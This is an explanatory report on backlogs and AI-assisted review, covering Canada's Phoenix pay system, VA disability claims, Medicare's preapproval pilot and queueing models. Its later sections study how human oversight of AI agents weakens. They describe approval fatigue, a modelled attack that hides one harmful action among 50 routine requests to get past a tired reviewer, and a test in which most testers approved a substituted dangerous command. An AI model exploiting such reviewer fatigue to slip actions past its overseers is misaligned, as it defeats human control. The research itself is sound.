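### Did staff cuts cause these backlogs?

Canada and Rhode Island both cut staff, and the Canadian figures show how much then depended on the new software. If the original 1,200 advisers had been fully occupied, Phoenix and the new centre would have had to eliminate 62% of the advisers' work for the remaining 460 to keep up. Even if they had eliminated half, which would have been a remarkable success, the 460 would still have faced 30% more work than they could do, while the original 1,200 would have had half their time free.

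If Phoenix increased the work instead, 1,200 fully occupied advisers would also have fallen behind, but more slowly. The audit's findings suggest that the software and the rules created a lot of work. Although the government had customised Phoenix for its many complex pay rules, staff still had to process some types of pay by hand. Departments also sent information late or with mistakes. In 2024–25, 29% of employees had an error in their basic or acting pay. In the transactions the auditors examined, data entry caused about two-thirds of the errors and late processing about one-third. More staff could reduce the delays but would not necessarily keep wrong data out of the system.

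The government has since hired many people, but the backlog still exists ten years after the launch, so the original cuts cannot be the only reason it has lasted. By 2018 the government had started to simplify some of the rules for retroactive pay, but by September 2025 it had not agreed with the unions on any further simplifications.

In Rhode Island, the governor's review also found that senior leaders had not been fully informed of problems during testing, and that the project's managers reacted too slowly when the system began to fail. Extra staff could not have processed the applications that the software had hidden, but the layoffs left fewer people to process the ones they could see. A backlog can also last a long time without layoffs. In the Dutch programme, the number of cases grew beyond what its procedures could handle.

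None of these audits and reviews measures how much of the backlog each cause produced. The strongest argument against the cuts is that both governments let experienced staff go before their new systems had worked under a full load, and so lost much of their fallback when they were most likely to need it. Rhode Island could recall some former employees within months, but Canada had moved the work to another town, which made it harder to bring the same people back.

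## When does AI shorten a queue, and when does it lengthen it?

Canada and Rhode Island let staff go because they expected new software to do much of the work. Organisations now have similar hopes for AI that gathers evidence or drafts decisions, but somebody still has to check its output and fix the mistakes that get through. Bartolucci and Vivo built a mathematical model of offices that use AI, in which this work forms a queue for human attention. They show that AI can reduce the average time staff spend on a case and still make cases wait longer.

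In their main example, staff need an average of one hour to handle a case by hand. With AI, a reviewer spends half an hour checking a draft. In 85% of cases there is nothing more to do. In the other 15%, an error escapes the check and takes an average of about 2.33 hours to repair. The average human time for an AI-assisted case is:

0.5 + 0.15 × 2.33 = 0.85 hours

AI therefore saves 15% of the staff's time. But handling times vary much more, because most cases now take half an hour while a few take nearly three hours.

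### Why a few long cases lengthen the wait

Imagine two offices with one reviewer each, where the average case takes an hour. In the first office, every case takes exactly an hour. In the second, nine cases in ten take half an hour and the tenth takes five and a half hours. A case that arrives while the reviewer is busy waits, on average, half an hour for the current case to end in the first office and 1.6 hours in the second. The wait is longer in the second office because the reviewer spends 55% of working time on the long cases, so a case that arrives while the reviewer is busy will probably arrive during a long one.

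The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, a standard result in queueing theory, takes this into account. It gives the average time a case waits before anyone starts work on it:

average wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × m / C

| Symbol | Meaning | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | Cases arriving per hour | λ | λ |
| m | Average hours of staff attention per case, including repairs | 1 | 0.85 |
| C | Hours of attention the team can give per hour | 1 | 1 |
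| ρ | Utilisation, which is λ × m / C | λ | 0.85λ |
| c² | Squared coefficient of variation of the handling times | 0.10 | 1.25 |

The squared coefficient of variation is the variance of the handling times divided by the square of their average. It is zero if every case takes the same time, and it grows as the times spread out. When it equals 1, the formula agrees with the simpler one in the first section, once the handling time is added.

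At 0.9 arrivals an hour, utilisation is 90% by hand, so the wait is 9 × 0.55 × 1 = 4.95 hours. With AI, utilisation is only 76.5%, and the wait is 3.26 × 1.125 × 0.85 = 3.11 hours. At 0.5 arrivals an hour the result is the other way round:

| Arrivals per hour | Wait by hand | Wait with AI | Wait plus handling, by hand | Wait plus handling, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.24 hours | 0.33 hours | 1.24 hours | 1.18 hours |
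| 0.5 | 0.55 hours | 0.71 hours | 1.55 hours | 1.56 hours |
| 0.9 | 4.95 hours | 3.11 hours | 5.95 hours | 3.96 hours |

The waits are equal at about 0.76 arrivals an hour. Below that rate, the office has enough spare time that a 15% time saving makes little difference to the wait, and the long repairs matter more. Above it, the saving moves the office away from its limit, where waits rise steeply.

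The last two columns weaken the paper's point, at least for this example. Applicants care about when their case is finished, and AI also shortens handling. If we count both waiting and handling, AI makes cases slower only between about 0.48 and 0.67 arrivals an hour, and by little more than a minute. The effect becomes serious when repairs vary more. If c² were 2.5 instead of 1.25, a case at 0.5 arrivals an hour would take 1.95 hours with AI and 1.55 by hand.

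Bartolucci and Vivo also calculate how much variation (c²) an office can tolerate before AI lengthens the wait. With the same 15% saving, the limit is 0.75 at 0.5 arrivals an hour and 2.58 at 0.9. Overloaded agencies therefore have the most to gain from AI, even if it makes some cases very slow.

### When AI can rescue an overloaded office

If 1.1 cases arrive each hour and each takes an hour by hand, the backlog grows without limit. AI can stop this only if an AI-assisted case takes less human time than a manual one:

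time to check + share of errors that escape × time to repair one < time by hand

If checking a draft takes half an hour and repairing one takes 2.33 hours, this holds as long as fewer than about 21% of the drafts need repair. The AI's drafting speed does not affect this threshold.

The office also has to use AI for enough of its cases. The smallest sufficient share is:

(λ × manual time − C) / (λ × time saved per case)

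At 1.1 arrivals an hour, 0.1 / (1.1 × 0.15), or 61%, of cases would have to go through AI to stop the backlog from growing. Above about 1.18 arrivals an hour, the backlog would grow even if every case went through AI.

These conditions depend on counting all the work of correcting errors, including work left to another department or the applicant. If that work is left out, AI-assisted cases will seem to need less work than they do.

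### Busy reviewers check less

So far every draft has received the same half-hour check. In practice, a reviewer can often see which drafts look risky, perhaps because a calculation is missing or a reference is vague, and can spend more time on those. But every minute spent on one draft delays the cases behind it, and this costs more when the queue is long. In the model, the reviewer checks a draft only if its chance of containing an error is above:

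threshold = θ / (κ × K)

Here θ is the loss from delaying other cases by spending an hour on this one, κ measures how quickly checking finds errors, and K is the loss from an undetected error. A longer queue raises θ, so more drafts go out unread.

In one of the paper's examples, the number of arrivals stays the same but risky drafts become more common. The average wait more than doubles, and the threshold for checking a draft rises from an 11% chance of an error to 33%. The reviewer now lets through a draft with a 25% chance of an error, which they would have checked before. They spend about 13 minutes checking a draft with a 50% chance of an error, down from 46.

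In the model, even a reviewer with perfectly sound judgement checks less when the queue is long, so trusting machines too much, a common explanation for poor checking, is not the only possible cause. Telling reviewers to be more careful would therefore not help much. They would need more time or fewer cases. Checking less is the best choice only if K includes all the harm an error causes. If a wrong refusal mainly harms the applicant and the office ignores that harm, reviewers will check too little even when the queue is short.

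### What the model leaves out

Bartolucci and Vivo chose their numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not measure them in a real office. Their model also treats a team as one server that takes one case at a time. In a team of ten, a case that takes all day occupies one reviewer while the other nine keep working, so a few long cases delay the others much less. The model therefore fits a small group of specialists better than a national agency with thousands of staff.

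It also assumes that all cases are alike, so if using AI for some of them shortens the wait, using it for all of them is always better. A real office can give the AI its simple cases and keep the difficult ones for staff, which should reduce the number of repairs. But real cases often arrive in bursts, which makes waits longer than the formula predicts.

Perhaps the most important difference is when errors are repaired. In the model, a repair is part of the original case, but in a benefits agency an error may come back months later as an appeal. Until then, the agency counts the case as finished, and the queue looks shorter than it will eventually be. This makes it hard to judge a new system from its first year or two of figures, including those for US veterans' claims.

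### Faster disability claims for US veterans

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses a tool called Automated Decision Support for disability claims. The tool retrieves records and checks them against the requirements, such as whether a Navy veteran served within 12 nautical miles of certain areas. Staff then see which requirements the evidence meets and decide the claim. According to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026), a senior official, Margarita Devlin, told Congress in April 2026 that average processing time had fallen from 141 to 81 days since January 2025. U.S. Medicine later reported an average of 77 days.

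The department counts a claim as backlogged only after 125 days. By that measure, the backlog fell from more than 264,000 claims to about 83,000, according to *Faster, Better, or Both?*, The Nimitz Group's summary of the April hearing. The backlog later dropped below 70,000.

There is good reason to think automation contributed. Paul Shute, who used to direct the department's benefits automation, told The War Horse, a news organisation that covers the military, that gathering and reviewing evidence took up about 86% of the time a claim was pending. The decision itself is one of the quickest steps. GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* reports that the department can now obtain records from private doctors automatically once the veteran signs a release.

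However, much of that 86% was probably time spent waiting for records, when nobody was working on the claim. Getting the records sooner shortens the veteran's wait but does not necessarily save many staff hours. To finish more claims, the department also needs the tool to reduce the time staff spend reading. An early version for high blood pressure claims did this only partly, because staff still had to search the veteran's file themselves, according to *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023), a report by the department's inspector general.

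### Hiring, overtime and older claims

The backlog was already shrinking before January 2025. Mark Takano, the senior Democrat on the House veterans' committee, said it had peaked at roughly 425,000 in summer 2024 (House Veterans' Affairs Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Takano's Remarks at Hearing on VA Disability Claims Backlog*, 2026). It fell by 7% or 8% a month from that peak to January 2025, and at about the same rate from then until March 2026. These figures are weak evidence of whether AI helped, because the department was using automated tools throughout.

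The peak came largely from the PACT Act of 2022, which extended benefits to many veterans exposed to burn pits and other toxic hazards. The department also encouraged them to apply. Similar surges have happened before. When the department recognised more diseases as consequences of the herbicide Agent Orange in 2010, it had to decide 260,000 new and previously denied claims, according to testimony by the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress (Thomas, 2026, *VA Disability Benefits*). Once such a surge ends, the backlog can shrink without any new tools.

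In October 2022 the department forecast that the PACT Act backlog would fall to about 100,000 by February 2025. It announced that the backlog had fallen below that level in February 2026, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Cohen (2026). Takano called the forecast fairly accurate, but it was about a year too early. Either the department received more claims than it expected, or it processed them more slowly.

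In April 2025, the department was receiving about 10,000 disability claims a day and finishing about 11,000, according to an official's statement to Congress reported by The Fulcrum. It had finished 8.5% more claims than in the same period a year earlier. At the earlier rate, it would have finished about 10,100 a day, and the backlog would have shrunk by only about 100 claims a day instead of 1,000. Arrivals were 91% of output, which is in the range where the model predicts the largest benefit from AI.

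But automation was not the only possible cause of the 8.5% increase. The department had hired many claims processors in earlier years, and they would have become faster with experience. Mandatory overtime cannot explain the increase, because the department only brought it back in May 2025, according to *VA Processes Record-Breaking Number of Disability Claims This Year* (2025), but it probably explains some of the later gains. *Faster Decisions, Stronger Outcomes*, from the Veterans of Foreign Wars, credits hiring, mandatory overtime and automation for the record output, and warns of burnout.

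By April 2026 most staff no longer had to work mandatory overtime, which Devlin told the committee was useful for a temporary surge but not as a long-term strategy. The backlog kept falling after that, which suggests that the department can now keep up without mandatory overtime. How long it can do so also depends on the number of staff, and Robles (2026) reported in *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* that Democrats were worried about staffing levels.

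The department also uses a national work queue to send claims to offices that have room for them. This can shorten waits even if each case takes just as long, because offices with spare hours can take claims from offices that have too many. But at the April hearing there were reports of employees who sometimes had no work assigned to them.

The average processing time also falls once staff have cleared most of the old claims, even if new claims take as long as before. Claims that have waited a year raise the average while staff are finishing them. Clearing these claims probably accounts for some of the drop from 141 to 81 days. A fairer test of automation would compare claims of the same type that arrived in the same month, with and without the tool.

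### Did the errors come back?

The department reports that 94% of its decisions are accurate, the highest rate in two years, but it counts each medical issue as a separate decision. When whole claims are counted, 83.31% are free of errors. The figures are compatible because a claim often covers several issues. If every claim had three issues and errors were independent, 94% accuracy per issue would leave 83% of claims without an error. Another official, Sandra Flint, defended the switch to counting issues, saying it shows more precisely where staff go wrong.

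Accuracy per claim is more useful for estimating return work, since one mistake is enough to bring a veteran back. The department completed 1,418,000 disability claims between October 2025 and 22 March 2026. If the 83.31% accuracy rate applied to all of them, nearly 240,000 contained at least one error. Not all of these will return, because some errors do not affect the payment and some veterans will not notice the error or will give up.

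Devlin told the committee that the share of decisions veterans challenge has stayed at about 11% to 13%. If so, the department has removed more work than it has postponed. It finished about 3 million compensation and pension claims in the 2025 fiscal year, about 500,000 more than its previous record. If veterans challenged 12% of decisions in both years, the extra 500,000 decisions would lead to 60,000 more challenges. If each challenge took three times as long as an original decision, those challenges would take as much time as 180,000 decisions, and the department would keep almost two-thirds of its gain.

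The result is sensitive to the 12%, though. If the share of challenged decisions had risen to just under 16%, the extra challenges would have used up the whole gain. Other figures give some reason to doubt that the share is stable:

| Type of challenge | What happens | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-level review | Another reviewer looks at the claim again | Pending reviews doubled between January 2025 and August 2026 |
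| Supplemental claim | The veteran applies again with new evidence | 685,669 in the 2025 fiscal year |
| Appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals | A judge decides | 169,747 pending in July 2025, the fewest since September 2020 |

The figure for higher-level reviews comes from *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* (Katz, 2026). A queue of reviews can double because more veterans ask for one, in which case the department has made more work for itself. It can also double because the department has moved staff to new claims and takes longer to answer reviews, which moves the wait from one queue to another.

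The number of supplemental claims comes from CCK Law, a firm that represents veterans. It is almost twice as large as 12% of 3 million, so Devlin's rate must either leave out many supplemental claims or count them differently. Some supplemental claims also concern decisions from earlier years. About half of all supplemental claims win the veteran at least part of what they asked for. New evidence can justify a different answer, so this does not mean that half of the original decisions were wrong. But the department might have avoided this work by collecting the evidence the first time, which is what the automated tool is for.

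The best evidence on the other side is the number of appeals pending at the Board, which Audacy reported. However, that number dates from July 2025, and because appeals can take years, few of the decisions made since January 2025 would have reached the Board by then.

In November 2026 Hogan reported that errors were soaring as the department relied more on automation. The employees' accounts of mistakes by the automated tool fit the model, in which staff spend some of the time they save on repairing errors. Thomas, speaking about AI tools in general, told Congress that employees often have to spend a lot of time correcting them, which makes their job harder.

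Some mistakes may have nothing to do with AI. Katz describes Paul Rushing, an Army veteran whose denial letter mentioned medical issues unrelated to his case. Rushing suspected somebody had copied text from another veteran's letter. Staff in a hurry can make such a mistake without an automated tool.

In 2024 the department's inspector general received an allegation that a senior employee in Philadelphia was approving hundreds of disability decisions a day without the required reviews. Even 200 a day would leave less than two and a half minutes for each. VA OIG's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) found that this had led to thousands of improper approvals. The case shows how quickly claims can leave a backlog if nobody reads them, though one employee's behaviour cannot show how reviewers in general respond to a long queue.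 The department says it now does extra checks on the work of staff with unusually high output.

An older computer error shows how long postponed work can go unnoticed. The department's former appeals system closed some appeals by mistake without telling the veterans, so these unresolved appeals counted as finished. According to U.S. Medicine, the department may have to reopen up to 90,000 cases from the three decades to 2025. Under a proposed settlement, the department would check 28,558 files itself, and nearly 65,000 more people could ask for a review.

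The department probably removed some work, because its output grew by a fifth and the number of pending Board appeals was falling. Some of that work may still return as reviews and supplemental claims. Nobody has published the figures needed to estimate how much, or to separate the effect of automation from that of hiring and overtime.

### Death benefits granted without staff

The department's software does make decisions by itself on one type of claim, the monthly benefit for survivors of veterans who died because of military service. It reads the application and death certificate, applies fixed rules, and can grant the benefit and send the letter. If it cannot grant a claim, it passes the claim to staff.

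VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined the roughly 8,100 claims that the software granted between September 2023 and August 2024. Nearly all of the decisions or letters broke legal or procedural requirements. Most listed only the death certificate as evidence, and many letters left out findings in the survivor's favour, which bind the department in later decisions. The evidence still supported the grant in most cases, but the inspector general estimated that at least 190 decisions, about 2%, led to improper payments totalling at least $2.7 million.

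These flaws probably caused little return work, because few people appeal when they receive what they asked for. If the department had to reissue 8,000 letters at half an hour each, the work would take 4,000 hours, or about two years for one person. Deciding the claims by hand would almost certainly have taken longer, so the automation seems to have saved work despite its faults. Because the software could grant claims but not refuse them, it also could not make automatic decisions against claimants, such as Michigan's fraud findings.

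However, the department left one known fault uncorrected for years. An analyst reported in April 2020 that the automated decisions did not list all the evidence. The department closed the report that month without changing anything, and the inspector general found similar errors in decisions from autumn 2025. The department's quality checks missed many of the flaws because it used a less demanding checklist for automated decisions than for staff decisions. In this case the department had chosen the lighter checks in advance, not in response to a long queue.

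The software's contribution to the shorter queue for these benefits is harder to estimate. Pending claims fell from 29,299 in January 2025 to 9,349 in March 2026, which the department attributes partly to giving them priority. In the year that the inspector general examined, the software granted about 31 claims per working day. In May 2025 the department said it was processing more than 1,000 payments or adjustments a day for these benefits. Staff must have done most of this work, although the figure includes tasks much simpler than deciding a new claim and the department was also expanding the automation.

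### Medicare's preapproval pilot

Veterans' claims needed a decision long before the department had AI, but Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, introduced AI together with a new approval step. Traditional Medicare rarely requires doctors to get approval before treating a patient, but since January 2026 a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) has tested preapproval for selected services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

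Private contractors use AI to help assess the requests, but only a clinician can refuse one. Doctors and hospitals can treat the patient without asking first, but the contractor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, planned a six-year pilot ending at the end of 2031, and the results so far come from its first year.

Hospitals in Washington State have reported waits of 15 to 20 days for a decision. CMS cites about three. Both can be right if they start and stop the clock at different points. The following timeline is invented, but each step in it is ordinary:

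| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The doctor orders the procedure |
| 5 | The hospital has collected the records and sends the request |
| 8 | The contractor turns it down because a document is missing |
| 13 | The hospital sends the request again with the document |
| 16 | The contractor approves it |

The hospital would record a wait of 16 days from the order to the approval. The contractor would record an average of three days, because it would count two requests, each answered in three days. Both figures are accurate, but only the hospital's comes close to what the patient experiences, and the patient may still have to wait for an appointment after the approval.

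The figures may also cover different cases, since hospitals are more likely to notice and report the slow ones. If the agency's average covers all six states, it could also hide a slow contractor in one of them, but that can explain only part of the gap. If each state sent the same number of requests and Washington's took 15 days, the other five would have to average 0.6 days for the overall average to be three.

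Both figures also come from parties with a stake in the pilot. The hospitals compiled the longer one, and they do extra work and may lose income because of the pilot. The shorter one comes from the agency that runs the pilot and wants it to succeed. To settle the dispute, somebody independent would have to follow the same requests from the doctor's order to the final answer, counting resubmissions as part of the original request.

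Even if everyone agreed on the waiting time, it would not show whether AI had slowed decisions. Patients who needed no approval in 2025 now have to wait for one, and they would also have to wait if people assessed every request without AI. Comparing that manual process with no preapproval would give the effect of adding preapproval, while comparing it with the AI-assisted process would give the effect of AI. AI could be making the wait considerably shorter than it would be under a manual process, while the pilot as a whole still makes patients wait longer than before.

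Medicare has required preapproval for a few other outpatient procedures since 2020. Waiting times for those procedures would be a closer comparison than no preapproval at all, though still a rough one because the procedures differ. A better test would randomly assign similar requests to contractors with and without AI.

In the invented timeline, an AI that answered instantly would cut six days from the wait and leave ten. The hospital spends those ten days collecting records and correcting its request, work that these services did not require before the pilot. Clearer instructions about which documents to send could eliminate the five days between the refusal and the second request, and one of the contractor's two reviews.

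## What changes when AI agents produce the work and ask for approval?

Medicare's contractors use AI to assess requests that hospitals send them. AI can also produce the requests. An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out a task of many steps by itself. A purchasing agent, for example, might detect that stock is low, compare suppliers, fill in an order and ask a manager to approve the payment.

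An office's caseload used to depend mainly on how many people applied, fell ill or changed jobs, but the number of requests from agents depends on how many agents an organisation runs. It can start another hundred in minutes, but may need months to hire a reviewer. Agents can start tasks without being asked, work through the night and repeat a failed step within seconds, like the programs whose retries kept servers overloaded. Agents that run the same software are also likely to get stuck at the same point, so their requests for help can arrive together.

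People check agents' work at two points. Before an action, such as deleting a file or paying a supplier, a reviewer decides whether to permit it. Afterwards, somebody may check the quality of the finished work. Answering a permission request may take seconds, while checking finished work can take hours.

### How many reviewers do 200 agents need?

Suppose 200 agents each send three approval requests an hour, and a reviewer needs two minutes for each request. The agents send 600 requests an hour and a reviewer can answer 30, so 20 reviewers are fully occupied, with no time for a break or a difficult request. Because requests arrive unevenly, the queue grows without limit.

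The Erlang C formula shows how much difference extra reviewers make. It comes from the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang's work on telephone exchanges, and it gives the probability P that a request has to wait because every reviewer is busy:

P = B / (B + S)

B = (aᶜ / c!) × c / (c − a)

S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)!

average wait = P / (cμ − λ)

Here c is the number of reviewers, λ is the total number of requests all the agents send per hour, and μ is the number of requests one reviewer can answer per hour. The load a = λ/μ is the number of reviewers the requests would keep busy, which is 20 in this example.

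| Reviewers | Utilisation | Requests that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | – | no stable average |
| 21 | 95% | 76% | 91 seconds |
| 22 | 91% | 57% | 34 seconds |
| 24 | 83% | 30% | 9 seconds |

These waits are short because the reviewers share one queue. A single reviewer who was as busy as the 21 would keep requests waiting for 40 minutes on average. But the team has little spare capacity, and ten more agents would bring the 21 reviewers back to 100% of capacity.

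*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), which proposes a design for controlling AI agents, uses this formula to argue that an organisation cannot choose its escalation rule separately from its staffing. In the paper's example, a purchasing agent needs a manager's approval for orders of €50,000 or more. If a lower limit doubled the approval requests in the 200-agent example, the organisation would need at least 41 reviewers instead of 21.

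The wait for approval also has to be shorter than the time in which somebody can still easily undo the action. If it is not, Besanson recommends adding staff, banning the action or refusing it automatically when nobody answers in time. The purchasing example allows ten minutes. Automatic refusal stops an overloaded team from letting risky actions through but leaves the agent's task unfinished. Besanson also suggests escalating earlier, which helps only if it does not add requests to the queue. Agents that take the rules into account when planning can propose fewer actions that need approval. If this halves the number of requests, Besanson expects it to help an overloaded team more than extra staff would.

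The formula assumes that requests arrive independently. But if a shared tool breaks, all 200 agents could ask for help at once, on top of their usual requests. The 21 reviewers can handle only 30 extra requests an hour, so they would need almost seven hours to catch up. With 24 reviewers, it would take an hour and 40 minutes.

The formula also assumes that agents keep sending requests while earlier ones wait. If each agent instead stops until it gets an answer, the queue can never be longer than the number of agents, and having too few reviewers leaves agents idle. If each agent works for 20 minutes between requests, 20 reviewers can keep up with 200 agents, which send about 540 requests an hour because they spend some time waiting. With 400 agents, the reviewers would answer 600 requests an hour, and about half the agents would be waiting at any moment. Doubling the number of agents would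 increase the work they get done by only about a tenth.

### Routine requests and the risky one

A reviewer who answers every request on time may have stopped reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, used to ask users by default before running commands or changing files.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) combines measurements of an automated guard, which decides what to escalate, with a model of a tired reviewer. For the measurements, Turan labelled 125 actions that a programming agent might take, with 42 marked as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Many were deliberately hard to judge. The guard used fixed rules for clear cases and an AI model's risk score for the rest. To avoid letting any dangerous action through unreviewed, it had to escalate nearly every safe one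 as well.

Turan also had an AI model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The cautious reviewer called 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. Agreement among the three was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Human reviewers might agree more or less.

Turan only models the effect of fatigue, assuming that a reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of requests, such as 25. Each further request lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. An attacker might hide one harmful action behind 50 routine ones. If the guard escalates 88% of the routine actions, the reviewer has already handled 44 requests when the harmful one arrives, and approves it about 40% of the time. If the guard escalates only 26%, the reviewer has handled 13 and still catches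 it.

When Turan applied the same assumptions to all 125 actions, escalating everything let 57% of the dangerous actions through. The best setting escalated 64% of all actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Turan acknowledges that this result follows directly from the assumption about fatigue. The reviewer in the model also never recovers by taking a break. Because the test set contains so many dangerous actions, these percentages are a poor guide to ordinary work, where most requests are harmless.

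Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. A careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users were careless. But users started a quarter of interactive sessions with all permission requests switched off.

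Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. During each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

This decline fits Turan's model, though testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue seems to be the smaller problem, because even early in a session about five in six testers approved the dangerous command. So Turan's assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything is far too optimistic for this task. The testers worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than developers on their own projects, but they knew that somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful.

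Careless approval can also make a team look adequately staffed. Two reviewers who spend ten seconds on each request could answer 720 an hour, more than the 600 that the 200 agents send. More careful reviewers would take longer and probably reject more, and an agent may respond to a rejection by proposing something else. If reviewers rejected 39% of requests and every rejection led to a new one, the 600 requests an hour would become about 980. At two minutes each, these would fully occupy 33 reviewers.

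### Where the queue moved in software development

Programmers check each other's work through pull requests, proposed changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the program. Software records each step, so researchers can follow what happens when AI speeds one up.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

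The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, partly because there were more developers. The number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company coped by changing how it reviewed:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
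| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People were still reviewing more than before. The share of pull requests with written comments fell from 39% to 21%, but the total had tripled, so the number with written comments rose by about two-thirds. The number that no person reviewed at all grew about ninefold.

The queue built up among pull requests that received written comments from a person. Before the surge, 90% of these were finished within about 63 hours. That time rose to about 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The equivalent figure for all pull requests peaked at about 66 hours and then fell, because more of them bypassed this slower queue.

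The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, which suggests that lighter human review did not cause a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues point out that many defects don't lead to reversals, and that maintenance problems may take longer to appear. The company was also unusually well prepared for AI, with many new projects and no limit on spending. Output doubled in the raw figures, but AI caused only part of that increase. The researchers' main estimate is that it raised a developer's output by 46%.

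In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked further along the process, at finished software. They compared more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub with similar developers a year earlier. Using all three generations of AI coding tools increased saved changes by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases (versions packaged for others to use) by 30%.

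The researchers attribute the difference to the human work still needed to review changes and prepare releases. They estimate that AI output and human effort are poor substitutes for each other, so even unlimited code would increase finished software by only a limited amount. However, they did not observe a queue of changes waiting for review. A developer who saves 2.8 times as many changes and publishes 1.3 times as many releases may be putting about twice as many changes into each release, in which case the number of releases would understate the gain. Demand may also have been a limit. New apps became more common in most of the four app stores studied, but their total use in the first three months did not increase.

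People who run many agents may skip review most often. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations on GitHub. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. Among people running fleets of agents, the share was about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, and later fell below 30%. Agents therefore explain at most part of the gap between this group and everyone else.

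### Security flaws found faster than people can check them

AI that searches for security flaws has created a queue of reports for software maintainers. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives partners access to a powerful AI model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports some flaws itself to the maintainers of open-source software, and a public ledger records the progress of these reports.

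The security firm VulnCheck published a critical review of the ledger, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, also reported on it. The counts are from early November:

| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
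| Duplicate of another finding | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| All findings, including those not yet public | 37,966 |

The largest queue seems to be at Anthropic, before the findings reach any maintainer. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 possible flaws found over six months, of which people had checked about 6,000. The company said its bottleneck was human capacity to validate the findings. At about 1,000 checks a month, checking the remaining 23,000 would take almost two years, even if the AI found nothing more. But the AI added nearly 12,000 findings in the two months to early November.

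A second queue is growing among the maintainers. As of September, VulnCheck had counted 202 fixed findings and 2,096 reported to maintainers. By November, the number reported but not fixed had more than doubled, while the number fixed had risen by only 15. Some reports turn out to be wrong or unimportant, but maintainers still have to spend time reading them. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. That leaves at most 44% as vulnerabilities, while Anthropic puts its overall rate of genuine findings at 94%. The two rates may measure different things, because a genuine fault in a program is not always a security problem.

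The number of fixes in the ledger probably understates what the project has achieved. Cornelißen (2026) compared VulnCheck's review with Anthropic's figures in *Glasswing* and concluded that part of the criticism misreads those figures. The ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own software. Public vulnerability records credit Anthropic with 442 flaws, twice the number marked fixed, so the ledger may also be missing some fixes. More than half of the open reports were about two months old or less in November, so many maintainers may not have had time to respond.

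Anthropic now lets open-source projects sign up for free regular scans. VulnCheck objects that this shifts the work of checking findings to the maintainers. That shift would shorten Anthropic's queue but could lengthen the maintainers' queue, though they have at least chosen to join.

### Could agents overload a public office?

These examples come from software, so the risk that agents flood a benefits agency's or tax office's queue with repeated or duplicate requests is an inference from them and from how agents work.

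Applicants' own agents could remove a natural limit on return work, because they could ask about an unfinished case every day and never give up. In the earlier example of an office with a backlog of 1,000, 5% of the people waiting called each day, and answering them took as much staff time as processing five cases. If every applicant's agent asked daily, answering would take as much time as processing 100 cases, which is the office's whole daily capacity.

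This would happen only if staff answered the questions. An office could let software answer routine enquiries about progress at almost no cost. But an applicant's agent may not accept the software's answer. If the office's system asks for a missing document and the agent keeps sending the wrong one, the two could exchange messages for hours. Staff may notice only when one of the systems escalates the case, perhaps with hundreds of messages to read.

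Agents could also make it much easier to appeal. Some of the extra appeals would come from people who were entitled to a benefit and would otherwise have given up. The office would have to handle these even if it could block every duplicate.

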